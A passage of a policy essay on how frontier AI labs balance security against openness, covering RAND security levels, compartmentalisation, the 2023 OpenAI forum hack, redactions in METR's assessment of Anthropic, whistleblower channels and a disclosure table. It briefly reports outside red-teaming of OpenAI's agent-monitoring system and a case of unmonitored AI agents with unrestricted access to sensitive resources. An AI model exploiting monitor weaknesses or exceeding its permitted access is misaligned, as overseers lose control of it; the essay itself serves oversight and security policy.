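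Each expert gave a yes-or-no rating of whether a method was feasible, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted the totals into a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that the experts agreed a method could work, not that it usually does. The researchers refer to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation, so readers can't see how social engineering compared with the alternatives. Only three of the 20 experts specialised in human intelligence, and only one in AI research. The researchers also didn't ask how much an attacker's success depends on what the lab has published.

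### What each level restricts

The insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) match the same five classes of attacker. The table lists the two studies' measures that are most relevant to openness.

| Level | For algorithmic insights | For model weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-disclosure agreements that cover insights | None |
| 2 | OPSEC training, sharing only with teams that need to know, protection for staff who report security concerns | Outside security reviews, rewards for people who find flaws, reporting severe breaches to law enforcement |
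| 3 | Screening of new staff in relevant roles, formal compartments with codewords | Background checks, caps on how many people can access the weights, decoys that most employees don't know about |
| 4 | Review of papers, posts and social media profiles, approval of foreign travel, reporting of personal relationships | Secrecy about details of the system that protects the weights, vetting of investors |
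| 5 | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, no discussion outside secure areas | Guards and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people with sensitive access |

Below ISL3, the restrictions mostly concern the secrets themselves. OPSEC training at ISL2 teaches researchers that someone may be trying to get information out of them, but it does not require the lab to take down its staff page. Some measures at the second level make a lab more open. Under SL2, for example, it would report a confirmed or suspected severe breach to law enforcement and other stakeholders, even where SB 53 does not require it.

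The protection for staff who report concerns is narrower than the *Right to Warn* letter calls for, because it covers concerns about security but not about the dangers of the models. It also starts one level later than the non-disclosure agreements, so a lab that stopped at ISL1 would have the agreements without the protection. This order is unfortunate because a trusted way to complain is a good defence against a recruiter who poses as a fellow critic.

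Compartments are the first measure that could conflict with a published team chart. At ISL3, each compartment has a codeword that does not describe its contents, and only authorised people may learn what it stands for. A lab could still announce that a named executive runs a large training team. But if it published a precise description of every small team's work, outsiders would learn much of what the codewords are meant to hide.

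SL3 calls for both secrecy and openness about security. A decoy, such as a fake copy of the weights, works only if intruders can't recognise it, although many of the experts RAND consulted doubted that decoys work at all. A lab can move a decoy if its location leaks, just as it can change a leaked key, so keeping decoys secret is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. At SL3, the lab should also tell employees that it monitors their use of the weights, because knowing this may deter them.

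At ISL4, security starts to limit what the public can read. Papers, blog posts and staff members' social media profiles go through review when they might reveal sensitive insights. The lab could still approve most of them, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not specify who should carry out the review or on what grounds a reviewer may refuse approval. A reviewer who works for the lab could withhold an embarrassing safety result as easily as a training method.

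ISL4 could also deter whistleblowers. The lab gives each team or user a slightly different copy of its critical data to trace leaks, and examines the content of some employees' communications for signs of an insider threat. The differences between copies would identify an employee who gave a document to a journalist as easily as they would identify a spy. A lab at this level needs stronger protection for people who report wrongdoing than it did at ISL2, but neither ISL4 nor ISL5 adds any.

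At SL4, a lab treats details of the system protecting its weights as sensitive. It would be hard for the lab to publish a detailed account of its controls, but it could still describe them in general terms, as most companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index already do. At ISL5, researchers may discuss protected insights only in approved secure areas, so they could hardly give an informative conference talk about such work, whether or not their names were public.

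### Hiding the staff

Neither study lists a measure, at any security level, to conceal who works at a lab. The closest thing is a hypothetical example that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use to explain compartmentalisation. In it, a lab has found a way to train models with much less computing power, and a researcher on another team needs to know how the method depends on the training data.

When a researcher asks about another team's method at a lab with no compartmentalisation, a colleague pastes all of it into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, she asks her manager, who gets a summary from the other team's leader. At ISL3, someone cleared for the compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system flags the transfer. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique marker. At ISL5, she doesn't know who is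 on the other team, so she sends her request through administrators who are not cleared to see the technical content. The summary reaches her on removable media under a two-person rule.

This secrecy is between colleagues, and it appears only in the example. But a lab that hides a compartment's membership from its own researchers could not sensibly publish it. The example therefore implies that a lab at ISL5 would have to stop publishing a complete chart of its most sensitive teams, even if the names of all its employees stayed public.

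At SL5, the top security level in the weights study, senior officials and anyone who handles sensitive material receive physical protection, such as security guards, and counterintelligence support to make them harder to threaten or extort. A lab would have little need for these measures if it expected those people's identities to remain secret.

Experts designing defences against the world's most capable states did not propose hiding staff, but the absence of a rule about staff names does not prove that publishing them is safe. Both groups of researchers started from methods of attack and asked what would block each one, and there is no sign that anyone asked the experts whether a staff page made those methods easier. A lab that followed ISL4 might also decide, when reviewing an engineer's social media profile, that the job description revealed too much.

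One possible reason is that a lab can make a bribed employee much less useful. At SL3, RAND offers several ways for researchers to work with weights without being able to copy them. One lets approved researchers run any code but limits each to a gigabyte of output a month. A thief with one such accomplice would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to remove a one-terabyte model. RAND advises labs to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the data or less, because a compressed or partial copy may be good enough. At a tenth, the theft would still take more than eight years. Fifty accomplices could finish in two months, but a plot of that size would be very hard to hide.

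No such limit works for an idea, so a spy still benefits from knowing which researchers hold an important insight, even when the lab's computers are well protected. Openness therefore conflicts more with protecting insights than with protecting weights, and a lab can set a separate security level for each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that protects its weights to level 4 and its insights only to level 2. Such a lab would keep details of its weight security private, but its security levels would not require it to review what researchers write about themselves.

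### The argument over productivity

In both studies, the experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more as the levels rose. Some of RAND's experts thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which some thought unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. The SL3 benchmark is a compromise that allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies.

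On the 2026 panel, some conventional cybersecurity experts questioned whether soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, while those from intelligence mostly considered them essential for defending against states. It is hard to know how much weight to give either group, because people tend to value the defences they know, but intelligence veterans may also have seen attacks that never became public.

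According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts who wanted strict security and experts who stressed its harm to productivity generally did not deny each other's concerns. They disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets were worth the disruption.

As a rough calculation, suppose that ISL4 slows research by 10%, the figure Aschenbrenner used, and that a successful spy would gain a full year of progress. The lab would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. It would still have a larger expected lead over the thief if the stricter rules reduced the annual chance of such a theft by more than 10 percentage points, or by more than 20 if the thief could use only half of what they stole. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. The calculation also leaves out the lab's domestic rivals, who would gain on it if they did not accept the same rules, and the public, which loses something when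 a lab publishes less.

AI researchers would bear most of the burden of limits on openness, but the 2026 panel included very few of them. The earlier study represents them better because it drew on many people from the labs, who were also divided.

### Where the labs stand

No lab has published an independent rating on either scale. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She co-leads an effort to prepare labs for SL5, which gives her good contacts but also a reason to stress how far the labs have to go.

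Her estimate may have been generous. In the same talk she said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops. SL2 requires a lab to store weights only on servers, so a lab that allowed this had not met it. The estimate is more than 18 months old, though, and labs have tightened their security since.

As OpenAI shows, it is hard for outsiders to assign a lab a security level. Its "information tenting" resembles the compartments of ISL3, while its fingerprint scanners and offline computers resemble ISL4 measures. But the levels are cumulative, so a few advanced measures do not make up for missing basic ones. At ISL4, a lab holds its most sensitive conversations in soundproofed rooms and keeps unapproved devices out of secure areas. The recorder hidden in OpenAI's executive conference room suggests that this room, at least, did not meet that standard.

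The labs' own commitments are hard to compare with these levels. When RAND surveyed the labs' frameworks in 2024, they often defined their levels by the attackers to be stopped but did not yet specify concrete security measures. Google DeepMind has since come closest to using the same scale. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 once AI substantially speeds up AI research, and SL4 once AI can automate it. These levels concern model weights, so even SL4 would not commit Google DeepMind to the ISL4 review of papers and profiles.

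Anthropic's earlier policy fell short of SL3 because it excluded sophisticated insiders, and the attacker class OC3 includes a senior member of the research team who turns against the lab. The policy still covered many of the outside attackers in that class. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes the kinds of controls that the company's more dangerous models need, but does not commit the company to withstanding a particular class of attacker. A spy can learn less from this than from Anthropic's list of exclusions, but the public also has fewer specific commitments to hold OpenAI to.

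If Thiergart's estimate is still roughly right, most labs are below the security level at which either study recommends restricting what staff publish. A lab that removes names or job titles today may have good reasons, but it can't say these benchmarks require it unless it also claims to be defending its insights against states.

### Preparing for the top level

The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart runs with Phil Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, is a group of about 40 people from across the industry. As of May 2025, it aimed to make it possible for US labs to deploy SL5 within three years, though labs would still have to decide whether to do so.

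Thiergart doubts that labs can copy the methods governments use to protect their own secrets. Security clearances take too long, and many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens. She thinks that extreme compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to live beside a remote data centre. Her objections apply to several measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later listed at ISL5, including separate staff for the most sensitive compartments and living quarters on site. Their positions are closer on clearances, because ISL5 accepts an equivalent form of vetting and Thiergart also wants a new system for checking staff.

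Her alternative relies heavily on making the labs' computer systems much simpler, so that attackers have fewer ways in. This could reduce the burden on staff who handle weights, but it would do much less to stop a researcher from talking too freely over dinner. Protecting insights from the strongest states would therefore probably still mean restricting what people say. She also leaves open whether a lab at SL5 could keep running its models for customers.

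Government guidance covers parts of the problem. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and the FBI, with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, issued advice on securing the data used to train and run AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it for their measures on handling documents and tracing leaked copies. The following month, the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency published a short guide to elicitation techniques, which a lab could use in its ISL2 training. The Five Eyes bulletin on networking sites is more relevant to public profiles. It recommends caution at a point where the RAND benchmarks do not yet require a review. A lab can follow it by advising staff to keep their names and employer on their profiles but leave out project details.

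## Whether outsiders can check a lab that withholds details

The public loses very little when an engineer leaves project details off a profile, but much more when a lab withholds information about a breach, a failed test or how fast its models are improving. The lab may have a sound security reason, but it may also want to avoid embarrassment or stay ahead of its competitors. Outsiders can't tell which from a redacted paragraph.

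### The theft from OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting that April. The public found out in July 2024, when The New York Times published an account from two anonymous sources, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

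The sources said the executives decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the theft a threat to national security. They did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

Neither reason concerns the risk of helping attackers. The hacker already knew about the theft, and once OpenAI had dealt with the intrusion, other attackers would have learned little from a short announcement. The first reason also doesn't account for the algorithmic insights that researchers' conversations may well contain, which a competitor might value more than a list of customers. The second reason relied on the company's own belief about who the hacker was, which the FBI was better placed to check, and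 even a private individual can sell stolen secrets to a government.

The OpenAI theft may have done little harm. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the newspaper in 2024 that even the theft of its latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. But outsiders could not judge the harm from the OpenAI theft for more than a year because they did not know about it. California's SB 53 would probably not require OpenAI to report such a theft today, since the hacker took no weights and hurt nobody.

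After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. Aschenbrenner said the company accused him of leaking other information, but that the real motive was political. In a podcast interview that June, he also said OpenAI had formally warned him for sharing the memo with board members and had told him when it fired him that the memo was a major reason. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation".

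These accounts contradict each other, and each side has an interest in its own version. Aschenbrenner had become a prominent critic of security at the labs, and OpenAI did not want to look like a company that punishes such criticism. The written warning and the record of his dismissal would probably show which account is accurate, but no outside body had the job of reading them in confidence.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

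Three years later, Anthropic let outsiders examine safety-related material that it said it could not publish. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that some of this material would be useful to malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, so outside evaluators would see it and publish their conclusions. The first team with "employee-like access" came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees could use the company's equipment and internal tools, but that Anthropic could require redactions.

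METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

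METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR wrote that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

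Anthropic gave a competitive reason for the redactions, saying they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A forecast of a future model's performance would not help a caller deceive the company's help desk, and METR's list of missing evidence includes nothing about staff names or security controls. A foreign intelligence service might want the material, but mainly to help its own country's labs compete.

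Despite the redactions, METR could disclose that Anthropic had cut something and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic also let METR publish an analysis of the company's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. Those scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other methods of calculation gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Even after seeing the secret evidence, METR said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

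The redactions probably remove little information about the size of the speed-up, since the public and private ranges are so similar, but they remove much more about whether it will continue. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the central conclusions that nobody observed a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz regrets, so readers who doubt this conclusion have nothing to check it against.

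### How far to trust the evaluator

METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and it disclosed possible conflicts of interest to help them decide whether to do so. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. That gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient even if the lab doesn't pay it.

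METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included the sample size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. This is a good sign for tiered disclosure, because a reviewer with confidential access publicly disagreed with the company that had granted it.

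In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. She accepts that outside scientists generally have to trust evaluators not to lie. But she thinks they should not have to trust an evaluator's judgement on hard scientific questions, because the science of these risks is too young for anyone's judgement to be authoritative. Publishing the evidence lets other scientists tell which evaluators are competent, and makes it harder for a lab to get away with hiring a friendly one. She considers METR's August report on the Hugging Face incident a fairly good example, since a careful reader's interpretation of it would be "about as good as mine". The Anthropic assessment fell well short of that standard.

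The lab also decides what an evaluator can examine. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion by then, so the decision is not evidence of a bad result. But outsiders lacked this kind of figure when OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power. Rivals might learn something about Anthropic's priorities from an exact figure, but they would learn much less if METR only confirmed that the safety share was above some minimum.

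A lab can also refuse an evaluator altogether. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A lab that publicly promises to work with evaluators can still choose which ones to work with and when.

### Two versions of the August risk report

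METR's access helped most when METR could compare Anthropic's private and published statements. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

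METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate.

Neither of Anthropic's general reasons for withholding information applies to this omission. An attacker could not use the company's doubts about its estimate, and a rival that already knew the figure was below two would gain almost nothing from learning that it was close to two. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it made the matter look more settled than the company believed it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic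 had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the private version and letting it describe how that version differed from the public one. It also published failures it could have kept quiet. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the August report revealed, for example, a case in which unmonitored AI agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. He took the report as mildly good news, provided that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the public version cannot check that condition, but someone with both versions can check part of it.

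### Parliament asks for the missing pages

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Faisal (2026) writes in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that the company could instead explain each redaction and had a week to reply.

Anthropic refused on December 4. White (2026), writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. She did not address each redaction individually. She accepted that withholding the information "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

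Anthropic may have withheld the details partly to protect the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier" because he thought AI was advancing dangerously fast. If he is right, giving other labs a way to go faster would harm the public as well as Anthropic. The redaction could therefore protect both, and outsiders can't tell from the company's stated reason which it cares about more.

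Byrne's answer, sent the same day, comes closer to separating the two. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Members of Parliament do not train AI models, so giving them the report could help a rival only if somebody leaked it, which is a real danger. If 20 members and staff read it and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. But Anthropic could let a few of them read it under supervision without keeping a copy. If it refused even that, concern about rivals would be a much less convincing explanation.

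Byrne wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that labs were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety". This claim goes further than the evidence. Anthropic had let METR publish an alarming headline conclusion and told the committee that it broadly agreed, which a company that only wanted to hide bad news would not do. However, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast.

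The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. He would have preferred fewer redactions in METR's report but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no report. A subpoena would not require the company's consent, but it might make other labs less willing to invite evaluators in.

### Why counting redactions can mislead

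SB 53 requires companies to describe and justify their redactions, so an outsider could in principle count how many redactions each lab attributes to security in its frameworks and risk reports. The examples in METR's reviews are too few for an industry-wide figure, and most come from one lab.

| Document | What the public did not get |
|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | Details of a checklist of assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some background on an interim report |
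| Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Five passages |
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, section on automated research | Internal tests and monitoring, and full results of a staff survey |
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | Nothing redacted |
| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

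The number of cuts is a poor measure of how much they matter, because a single passage could contain a supplier's name or the only evidence for an important claim. Sato, a METR employee, listed the GPT-5 redactions in an online comment and said that none of them affected METR's conclusions. METR (2026) was able to read the five passages missing from the Opus 4.6 report.

A company can also leave evidence out without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions that the company had asked METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude it. Judged by the number of redactions, the February report would look more open than the one on Opus 4.6. SB 53's duty to explain redactions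 does not help much, because a company that never put the evidence in the document has no redaction to explain.

The reviews also differ in their terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed it entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But the public might never learn that a vetoed review existed, so a count of redactions would not include it.

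### Fewer people who could notice

Outsiders often learn from employees what a lab is hiding. About half a dozen people told a journalist that the Superalignment team had not received its computing power, and two told The New York Times about the stolen forum discussions. Compartmentalisation means that fewer people know each secret, so fewer could reveal it to a journalist or sell it.

Suppose 50 employees can see that a lab is concealing a dangerous test result, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If the lab restricts the information to five people, the chance falls to about 23%. If each employee has a 2% chance of being dishonest, as Nevo estimates, the same restriction would cut the risk of a leak from about 64% to 10%. To restore the original 92%, each of the five would need about a 40% chance of reporting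 the result, eight times the original 5%.

These percentages are invented, and colleagues do not decide independently. The real effect could be worse, because wrongdoing is sometimes visible only to someone who knows two facts. One employee may know that a model failed a test, and another that the lab released it unchanged. If they work in separate compartments, neither has anything to report. In the mosaic theory, combining facts threatens security, but here the need to combine them hinders oversight.

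Monitoring adds to the problem, because the marked documents and message checks in RAND's stricter benchmarks can expose critics too. If this made each person half as likely to report, the chance of a report from the group of five would drop from 23% to 12%. Fear of punishment can deter employees even if they have never seen the lab punish anyone.

A lab can avoid some of this conflict by choosing what to restrict. A training method is much more useful to a spy than a failed safety test, so the lab could limit access to its code while letting many more employees read its test results. The conflict is harder to avoid when a test result reveals the method or shows how to misuse the model.

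### Protected channels, boards and security audits

SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but only if their work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on their report, and share reports with the company's officers and directors at least quarterly. An engineer in another team who comes across the same danger by accident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Compartmentalisation makes this gap more important, because the few people who can see a problem may not be the ones SB 53 protects.

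There is little evidence yet on whether whistleblowing channels work. The Future of Life Institute (2025) included questions about whistleblowing policy in its survey of Anthropic. The answers can show that a channel exists, but not whether employees trust it or what happens to those who use it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, ten months after SB 53 took effect, doesn't show whether such channels work either, because the two sides disagree about the reason.

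Giving employees access to the board may not be a stronger safeguard. Aschenbrenner's memo reached OpenAI's directors, and by his account he was fired for sharing it with them. By OpenAI's account, the company heard his concerns and fired him for something else. OpenAI has since appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, to its board and to a committee on safety and security. He should be able to recognise a serious security complaint if it reaches him.

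A board also has to use its powers. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report, but had not done so when the company published it. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway, under terms it had agreed with the company. A review commissioned by the trust might have been more independent, particularly if the trust, rather than the company's managers, had decided on redactions.

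Independent security audits do not require an employee to take a risk. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected the system in use, but METR had not verified this. The exercise is evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses a lab has missed, and that the public can learn about them without getting instructions for an attack. It is weaker evidence about protection against theft, because the testers examined the monitoring of AI agents rather than the controls on employees and visitors.

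Auditors need good security too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May it noticed attackers probing its systems. They tried and failed to get internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. If it had kept copies of Anthropic's redacted evidence on an exposed system, an intruder could have obtained material that Anthropic would not show to Parliament.

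## What to publish and what to withhold, item by item

Confidential copies can leak, so a lab can't simply hand every awkward fact to an auditor and must decide about each kind separately. Suppose a lab employs 2,000 people, 30 of whom can access the weights of its best model. It has reached SL2 and is working towards SL3, which is where Thiergart estimated most frontier labs were in 2025.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Phishing Attacks Defending Your Organisation* asks what visitors to an organisation's website need to know, and which details they don't need but attackers could use. A lab can ask similar questions about any fact it might publish: what outsiders could check with it, what attackers would gain that they couldn't get elsewhere, and whether a less revealing version would serve outsiders just as well.

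There is some evidence that withholding details discourages attackers. *Secure Online Presence*, by CPNI (the predecessor of the UK's National Protective Security Authority, or NPSA), summarises research on how people planning an attack use a target's website. They were discouraged if they could not find out about the organisation's structure or personalities, and encouraged if security did not seem to be a priority or the website revealed a weakness they could exploit. The hardest targets showed that they had security measures but gave few specifics. This suggests that a lab should not keep entirely silent about security. But CPNI gives no figures, and the research seems to concern physical attacks at least as much as fraud, since a lack of photographs of the physical site also discouraged attackers.

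American advice is stricter. CISA's *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks* tells people not to give out information about their organisation's structure or networks unless they are certain of the other person's authority to have it. This is a good rule for answering a stranger's call, but applied to a lab's website it would rule out even a simple chart of the safety teams. These agencies advise on security, and their guidance does not cover what the public loses when a company with dangerous technology becomes harder to supervise. The verdicts below are based on both security and public oversight.

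| Item | Tell the public | Keep confidential | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer responsible for safety | Name, duties, dates of arrival and departure | Personal contact details | Very little |
| Head of security | The same, unless someone has made a credible threat | Personal contact details | Advocates of restriction may prefer to publish only the post |
| Full organisation chart | Names of the chief executive and direct reports, and a chart of safety and security teams without names | The rest, which auditors can inspect | Advocates of openness may want more names in the safety teams |
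| Team sizes and budgets | Yearly safety headcount and share of computing power | Exact computing figures and the size of very small teams | Advocates of restriction fear helping rivals |
| Paper author lists | Names of authors who agree | Who built which part of the training system | Advocates of restriction may want a group name on sensitive papers |
| Names of people with weight access | An upper limit on their number, checked by an auditor | The list itself | Hardly any |
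| Direct phone numbers and email patterns | A switchboard number, shared mailboxes and the official email domain | Direct lines and staff address lists | Hardly any |
| Job adverts naming internal tools | Team, duties and general skills | Product names, until a late interview | Hardly any |
| Security level and who verified it | Level, date, scope and verifier | The controls that failed | Advocates of restriction may want to hide a low level |
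| Supplier lists | Auditors, evaluators, cloud providers and data suppliers | Help-desk and login suppliers | Whether to name data suppliers |
| Past incidents | A summary once the lab has closed the gap | Technical details, which the regulator gets at once | How serious an incident must be, and how long the lab may wait |
| Safety evaluation results | All results, including failures | Prompts and methods that would help someone misuse a model | Evidence that might help rivals |

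### Leaders, charts and budgets

Outsiders need the name of the officer responsible for safety, and an attacker gains little from it, because people in such posts usually speak in public anyway. An attacker could still use the name for impersonation, as in the emails from a supposed Anthropic employee that Otto described, so the lab should also tell outsiders how to check messages that appear to come from its leaders.

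A lab can name someone without publishing their direct contact details. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares, names the chief executive and the president but gives only a general telephone number and a mailbox address for both.

The same reasoning mostly applies to the head of security, and CPNI's research suggests that visible leadership on security might deter some attackers. But the public has less need for this name. If the head of security has received a credible threat, the lab could disclose that the post exists, the holder's qualifications and the date it was filled, and give the name only to the regulator. Advocates of restriction might prefer to do this in every case. The loss would be modest, provided outsiders could still learn promptly of a vacancy like Twitter's in 2020.

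A full organisation chart is much more revealing. MITRE records that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, has collected information on its victims' hierarchies. Lazarus Group, also North Korean, has studied public information about a target to aim its emails at particular departments or people. MITRE's *Search Victim-Owned Websites* (2020) adds that Kimsuky has searched target companies' own sites. This is stronger evidence that attackers read what their victims publish than the seven attacks on companies were, though MITRE does not establish that any attack would have failed without the published information.

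If every manager at the lab has eight direct reports, naming the chief executive and the next level down identifies nine of the 2,000 employees. Naming one more level would add 64 people, and many of those names would help a caller pose as an employee's manager. The lab can name only the first nine and publish a chart of its safety and security teams that shows only which post each team reports to. Readers could then see whether a safety team reports to the head of a product, and whether the lab has merged or closed it.

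Advocates of openness could fairly object that the person who decides whether a model passes its safety tests may be three levels down. In that case the lab should name that person because of the decision they make, whatever their rank. Advocates of restriction could object that even a chart without names helps an attacker sound like an insider. It does, but a help desk that trusts callers because they know a team's name is a more serious weakness than the published chart.

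Team sizes and budgets reveal whether a lab has kept its promises, as the dispute over the Superalignment team's computing power showed. They are almost useless to someone trying to deceive an employee. Rivals are more likely to benefit, but the lab can publish the proportion of its computing power that goes to safety each year without the total. Some totals are public anyway, such as the roughly $800 billion in computing commitments that, according to Mowshowitz, appears in Anthropic's share filing.

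The lab should be careful about publishing exact headcounts for very small teams. If it reports that three people work on a subject and a paper on that subject has three authors, readers can probably identify the whole team. It could report any team of fewer than ten as "under ten", as statistical agencies often do with small groups.

### Authors and people with access

According to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, an attacker can search for papers by authors who work at the target organisation. Francia and colleagues' results suggest that the shared project is the most useful part of an author list to a phisher. An attacker often can't find the project elsewhere, since a researcher's own profile may name the employer but not the project.

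Author lists give researchers credit and let outsiders see who has stopped working on safety. A group name such as "the alignment team" would protect the authors but lose both benefits. A better compromise is to keep the names but omit contribution notes that identify who built the training infrastructure. Authors should be able to leave their names off, and the paper can give a shared address for correspondence.

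Advocates of restriction may object to this compromise and want a group name instead of individual names on any paper close to a secret training method, because a spy who wants an idea needs to know who has it. But if the method is that sensitive, the lab should first ask whether to publish the paper at all. If reviewers have approved the content, the names alone are a weaker reason to worry.

By contrast, the public has no obvious use for the names of the 30 people who can reach the weights. An attacker who approached ten employees at random would have only about a 14% chance of reaching any of the 30, but one with the list could go straight to them. Professional Security reports that CPNI advised people not to advertise their security clearance online, for much the same reason. A recruiter learns much less from a job title such as "engineer" than from a profile that mentions managing the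 weights.

Outsiders need to know whether the lab limits access. It could publish an upper limit on the number of people with access, such as 50, which an auditor has checked against the real list. A lab that follows the ISL3 measures listed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already records which named people may open each compartment of sensitive information. If it keeps a similar record for the weights, an auditor could read it on the premises without taking a copy. This is compatible with all three positions, because nobody has argued that the public should supervise individual engineers.

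### Contact details, job adverts and suppliers

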